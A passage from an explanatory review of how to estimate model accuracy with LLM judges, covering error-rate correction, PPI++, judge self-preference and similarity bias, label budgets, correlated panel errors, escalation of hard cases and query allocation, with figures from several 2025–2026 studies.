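More judgments would not correct the estimate. After 10,000 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 61 to 64 percent, which is narrow but excludes the correct value. Only new labels on the stronger model's answers would reveal the problem. With the right TNR, the formula gives 0.225/0.45 = 50 percent.

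In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this failure in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with known answers. Mistral Large was the judge. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
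|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, one set of error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better than Qwen, but correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful.

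PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, handles a weak judge more gracefully. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (share accepted in the full set − share accepted in the labelled sample).

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human labels. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In biology, PPI++ was the only method that clearly got the direction of the difference right, though it overstated the size.

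Fiedler suggests checking whether J differs between the tested models before sharing error rates, but the mathematics result shows that this check isn't enough. There, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were almost tied.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it still works when the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the test set, whereas prediction-powered methods become biased. Their argument assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but they changed in Fiedler's biology test. Labelling a random sample of each tested model's own answers avoids both problems, and PPI++ is then usually the better choice. Whatever the method, Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and saying whether the models shared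 a set of labels.

### Why error rates differ between tested models

Judges tend to rate their own outputs too highly, a bias called self-preference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) list it among the biases that can distort comparisons between models in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. Using a different model as the judge only partly solves the problem, because different models can make the same mistakes.

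Suppose a judge model is grading answers to the question of which planet has the most known moons. The correct answer is Saturn, but the judge would itself answer Jupiter. It will probably mark "Jupiter" right and "Saturn" wrong, so a tested model that makes the same errors as the judge gets a higher score than it should.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using nine judges and 39 tested models. The tested models answered 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions both as multiple choice, which gave their true accuracy, and in free form, which the judges marked without an answer key. The team measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they chose the same option than their accuracies would produce by chance. Two models that make the same mistake count as more alike than two that make different ones.

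As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice form and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41. Across all the tested models, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with similarity to the judge. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble each other. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but were still statistically significant for every judge. They were weaker for larger judges, at 0.42 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.60 for Qwen2.5 7B.

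The study is correlational, since nobody knows how to make a model less like another without also changing its ability. But the mechanism is plausible, and it makes some common precautions look weak. To avoid self-preference, *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025) used one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write legal answers and the next version to judge them, but the two versions probably share many of their errors.

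Choosing a judge from another developer helps, but it may help less each year. Goel's team also compared 130 open models, sorted into five groups by accuracy, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, and the comparison used only multiple-choice questions. If the trend has continued, the strongest judges and the strongest tested models now make more of the same mistakes than earlier ones did.

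### How many human labels a judge can save

The cost example assumed known error rates, but in practice someone has to pay for the labels that reveal them. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score when the rates are estimates:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁]/J².

Here n is the number of judgments, m₀ the number of labelled wrong answers and m₁ the number of labelled correct ones. More judgments shrink only the first term, so reducing the other two requires more labels.

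The next table uses the two methods' variance formulas to show how many labels each needs for a standard error of 2 points when p is 0.5 and verdicts are unlimited. Without a judge, people would have to label 625 answers.

| Judge's accuracy on both kinds of answer | Labels, Rogan–Gladen | Labels, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,111 | 400 |
| 90% | 352 | 225 |
| 95% | 147 | 119 |

This can reverse the earlier result about price. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses $5 as an example price for one human judgment. At that price, with PPI++ and 3,000 verdicts, the 80 percent judge needs about 432 labels and costs $2,190 in total. The 95 percent judge needs 143 labels and costs $1,015, although its verdicts are ten times as expensive. A cheap judge saves money when good labels already exist, but often costs more overall when labels have to be bought.

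With the Rogan–Gladen formula, the 80 percent judge gives a worse estimate than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that at p = 0.5, the judge has to be right about 85 percent of the time on both kinds of answer before the corrected score beats the human labels. The requirement is stricter when the tested model is very good or very bad. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time meets it only if p is between 17 and 83 percent.

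Lee's team tested seven judges on pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, treating users' votes as correct. None met the 85 percent threshold, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini met it. However, the threshold is for the Rogan–Gladen formula, and PPI++ can get some value from a weaker judge.

Splitting the labels well also helps a little. Lee's team recommend a small pilot, with about ten labels of each kind, and then a ratio of

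m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √((1 − TNR)/(1 − TPR)).

If the evaluator has a TPR of 90 percent and a TNR of 70 percent and accepts half the answers, the calibration sample should contain about 1.7 wrong answers for every correct one. This split suits the Rogan–Gladen formula, but PPI++ as written above needs a random sample.

When the tested model is at the frontier, the possible saving is much smaller than in the table. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. The savings in the table could exceed 80 percent because the judges were right far more often than the tested model.

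The PPI++ calculation shows where the limit comes from. With unlimited verdicts, the share of labels saved is the squared correlation between verdicts and true labels, which is

J² × p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q)).

This figure is 26 percent when the judge and the tested model are both right 80 percent of the time, 39 percent when both are right 90 percent of the time, and 49 percent when both are right 99 percent of the time. It approaches but never reaches one half. A very good tested model makes few errors, and an equally accurate judge's own errors are about as common as the ones it is meant to find.

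Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments. The limit doesn't apply when the judge has an advantage, such as an answer key, that makes it more accurate than the tested model.

### Repeated verdicts and panels

A researcher who can't afford a larger judge might run a small one several times and average the results, or combine several small ones. How much this helps depends on whether the verdicts go wrong together. Suppose each verdict's error has variance v, and any two errors on the same item have correlation ρ. The average of k verdicts then has variance

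(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

so k verdicts are worth as much as

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Survey statisticians use this formula for people who live in the same household. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive it for repeated samples from a language model. Five verdicts with ρ = 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. As k grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand verdicts are worth less than 1.7.

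To estimate a model's average score, it is much better to collect one verdict on each of five answers than five verdicts on one answer. Repeats are useful mainly when there are no more answers to judge or when each item's own score matters. They add no information if the judge gives the same verdict every time, as Qwen 3 8B nearly did in the study by Norman's team.

Voting can also make a wrong verdict more likely. If a judge accepts a subtly flawed proof 60 percent of the time, the majority verdict will be wrong 68 percent of the time with five votes and 98 percent of the time with 101. Bay and Yearick show that this happens whenever the most common answer is wrong.

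Panels of different models do better because their errors are less alike, but the gain is still far smaller than the same number of independent judges would give. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items with known labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten open models on 1,133 pairs from RewardBench. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 model-prompt pairings to check labels for products in online shops.

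| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Ceiling for a larger panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The ceiling assumes that any added judges would be as correlated as the existing ones. Adding another model family usually helps more than adding another prompt. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The whole panel still beat each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when it is worth far fewer independent votes than it has judges.

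A panel of small judges can be more accurate than one large judge if the panel is big enough and its members' errors are independent. Under that assumption, three judges that are each right 80 percent of the time would reach 90 percent by majority vote, less than a single judge at 95 percent, while seven would reach 97 percent. Real errors aren't independent, however. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. No way of counting those nine votes could have been right more than 94.9 percent of the time.

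A panel of three judge models from different families is sensible if together they cost much less than one large judge. Beyond about three, the money is probably better spent on a stronger model or more labels.

### Escalating hard cases

A researcher can run a cheap judge on every item and pass only the doubtful cases to a large judge or a person, instead of paying for the large judge every time. If the cheap judge costs 1 cent an item, the large one costs 10 cents, and a fifth of the items go to the large judge, the average cost is 3 cents an item.

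The accuracy depends on how many of the cheap judge's errors are among the doubtful cases it passes to the large judge. Suppose the cheap judge gets 20 items in 100 wrong, and 10 of those errors are among the 20 items it passes on. If the large judge gets 18 of those 20 right, the total is 70 + 18 = 88 correct. If the researcher had instead picked the 20 items at random, and the large judge had its usual accuracy of 95 percent, the total would be 64 + 19 = 83. Passing on the doubtful cases gives the better result even though the large judge is slightly less accurate on them because they are harder.

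Two inexpensive ways to flag doubtful verdicts are to check whether the verdict changes when the two replies swap places, and whether judges from different families disagree. Neither check catches errors that the cheap judges share, so people should also review a random sample of unflagged cases. The researcher should measure the TPR and TNR of the whole system rather than of each judge separately.

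Enguehard and colleagues describe a commercial use of this approach. Their judge splits a legal answer into separate claims, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important points that are missing. The results help decide which answers lawyers should review, and the company behind the system reports that this saves time. But on the company's own data, the judge's relevance scores correlated at only 0.37 with the lawyers' scores, so leaving the other answers unchecked would be risky.

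Spending more on the cases near a decision also works for rankings. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies how to find the best few items in a list through pairwise comparisons. With 120 comparisons by a Llama judge, correcting for the judge's biases raised the share of top items found from 50 to 61 percent. Choosing comparisons near the cut-off as well raised the share to 82 percent. For most targets, the corrected Llama judge cost less than a frontier judge. The frontier judge found all the top items for about 42 cents, so it was worth paying for only when the last few mattered.

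### Where to spend the queries

Saha and colleagues study how to divide a fixed number of queries among items when a judge's scores vary from one run to the next. The best share of the budget for item i is proportional to the variance of its scores, σᵢ². An answer whose scores range from 1 to 5 therefore needs many more queries than one that gets 4 out of 5 every time.

The variances aren't known in advance, so the ROBIN-HOOD method first queries every item equally to estimate them. It then sends each query to the item with the highest ratio of estimated variance to queries so far. It uses a high estimate of the variance so that it doesn't stop querying an item too early because the first few scores happened to agree.

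The team tested this on 1,000 prompts and replies, using scores from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano on four attributes such as helpfulness. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the largest error on any item was 0.27 points after 50,000 queries. Splitting the queries equally gave an error of 0.41 with the same number of queries and 0.29 with 100,000.

Saha's team conclude that the method needs about half as many queries, which is somewhat generous. In four of their eight tests, ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 queries did at least as well as an equal split of 100,000, but in the other four its error was 6 to 22 percent larger. It also used about 20 queries per item before it began to adapt, which is more than most evaluations use per item. And it reduces only the random variation in the judge's scores, so extra queries won't correct for a judge that consistently overrates long answers.

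How the judge reads its material can matter as much as the number of queries. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 judges on the work of research agents, which search for information over many steps and then write a report. Each of the 472 test cases pairs an agent's original work with a copy containing one planted fault. The judge scores each version separately and passes if it rates the original higher. Ties count as failures, so a judge can score well below 50 percent.

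Even the best detection rates were low, at 45.7 percent for faults in reasoning, 54.5 percent for faults in using tools and 47.5 percent for faults in the final report. More expensive settings were usually more accurate, and the most accurate were expensive ones that had the judge compare both versions directly and write out its reasoning. But more expensive models were not reliably better. GPT-5-mini detected 43.5 percent of the faults in reports, while the more expensive GPT-5.4 detected 38.0 percent.

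Judging one step at a time made a bigger difference. For faults in reasoning, with no scoring rubric, the rate for Qwen3 32B rose from zero to 34.3 percent, above the 22.9 percent for GPT-5.4 reading the whole record. GPT-5.4 itself rose to 56.4 percent when judging single steps. Part of this gain probably comes from showing the judge the altered step. A real user doesn't know where the fault is and would have to pay for a verdict on every step. Some faults, such as drifting off the topic, were also easier to detect from the whole record. For long agent tasks, a researcher should try a cheap judge on single steps before paying for an expensive one to read everything, and include the cost of all the steps in the comparison.
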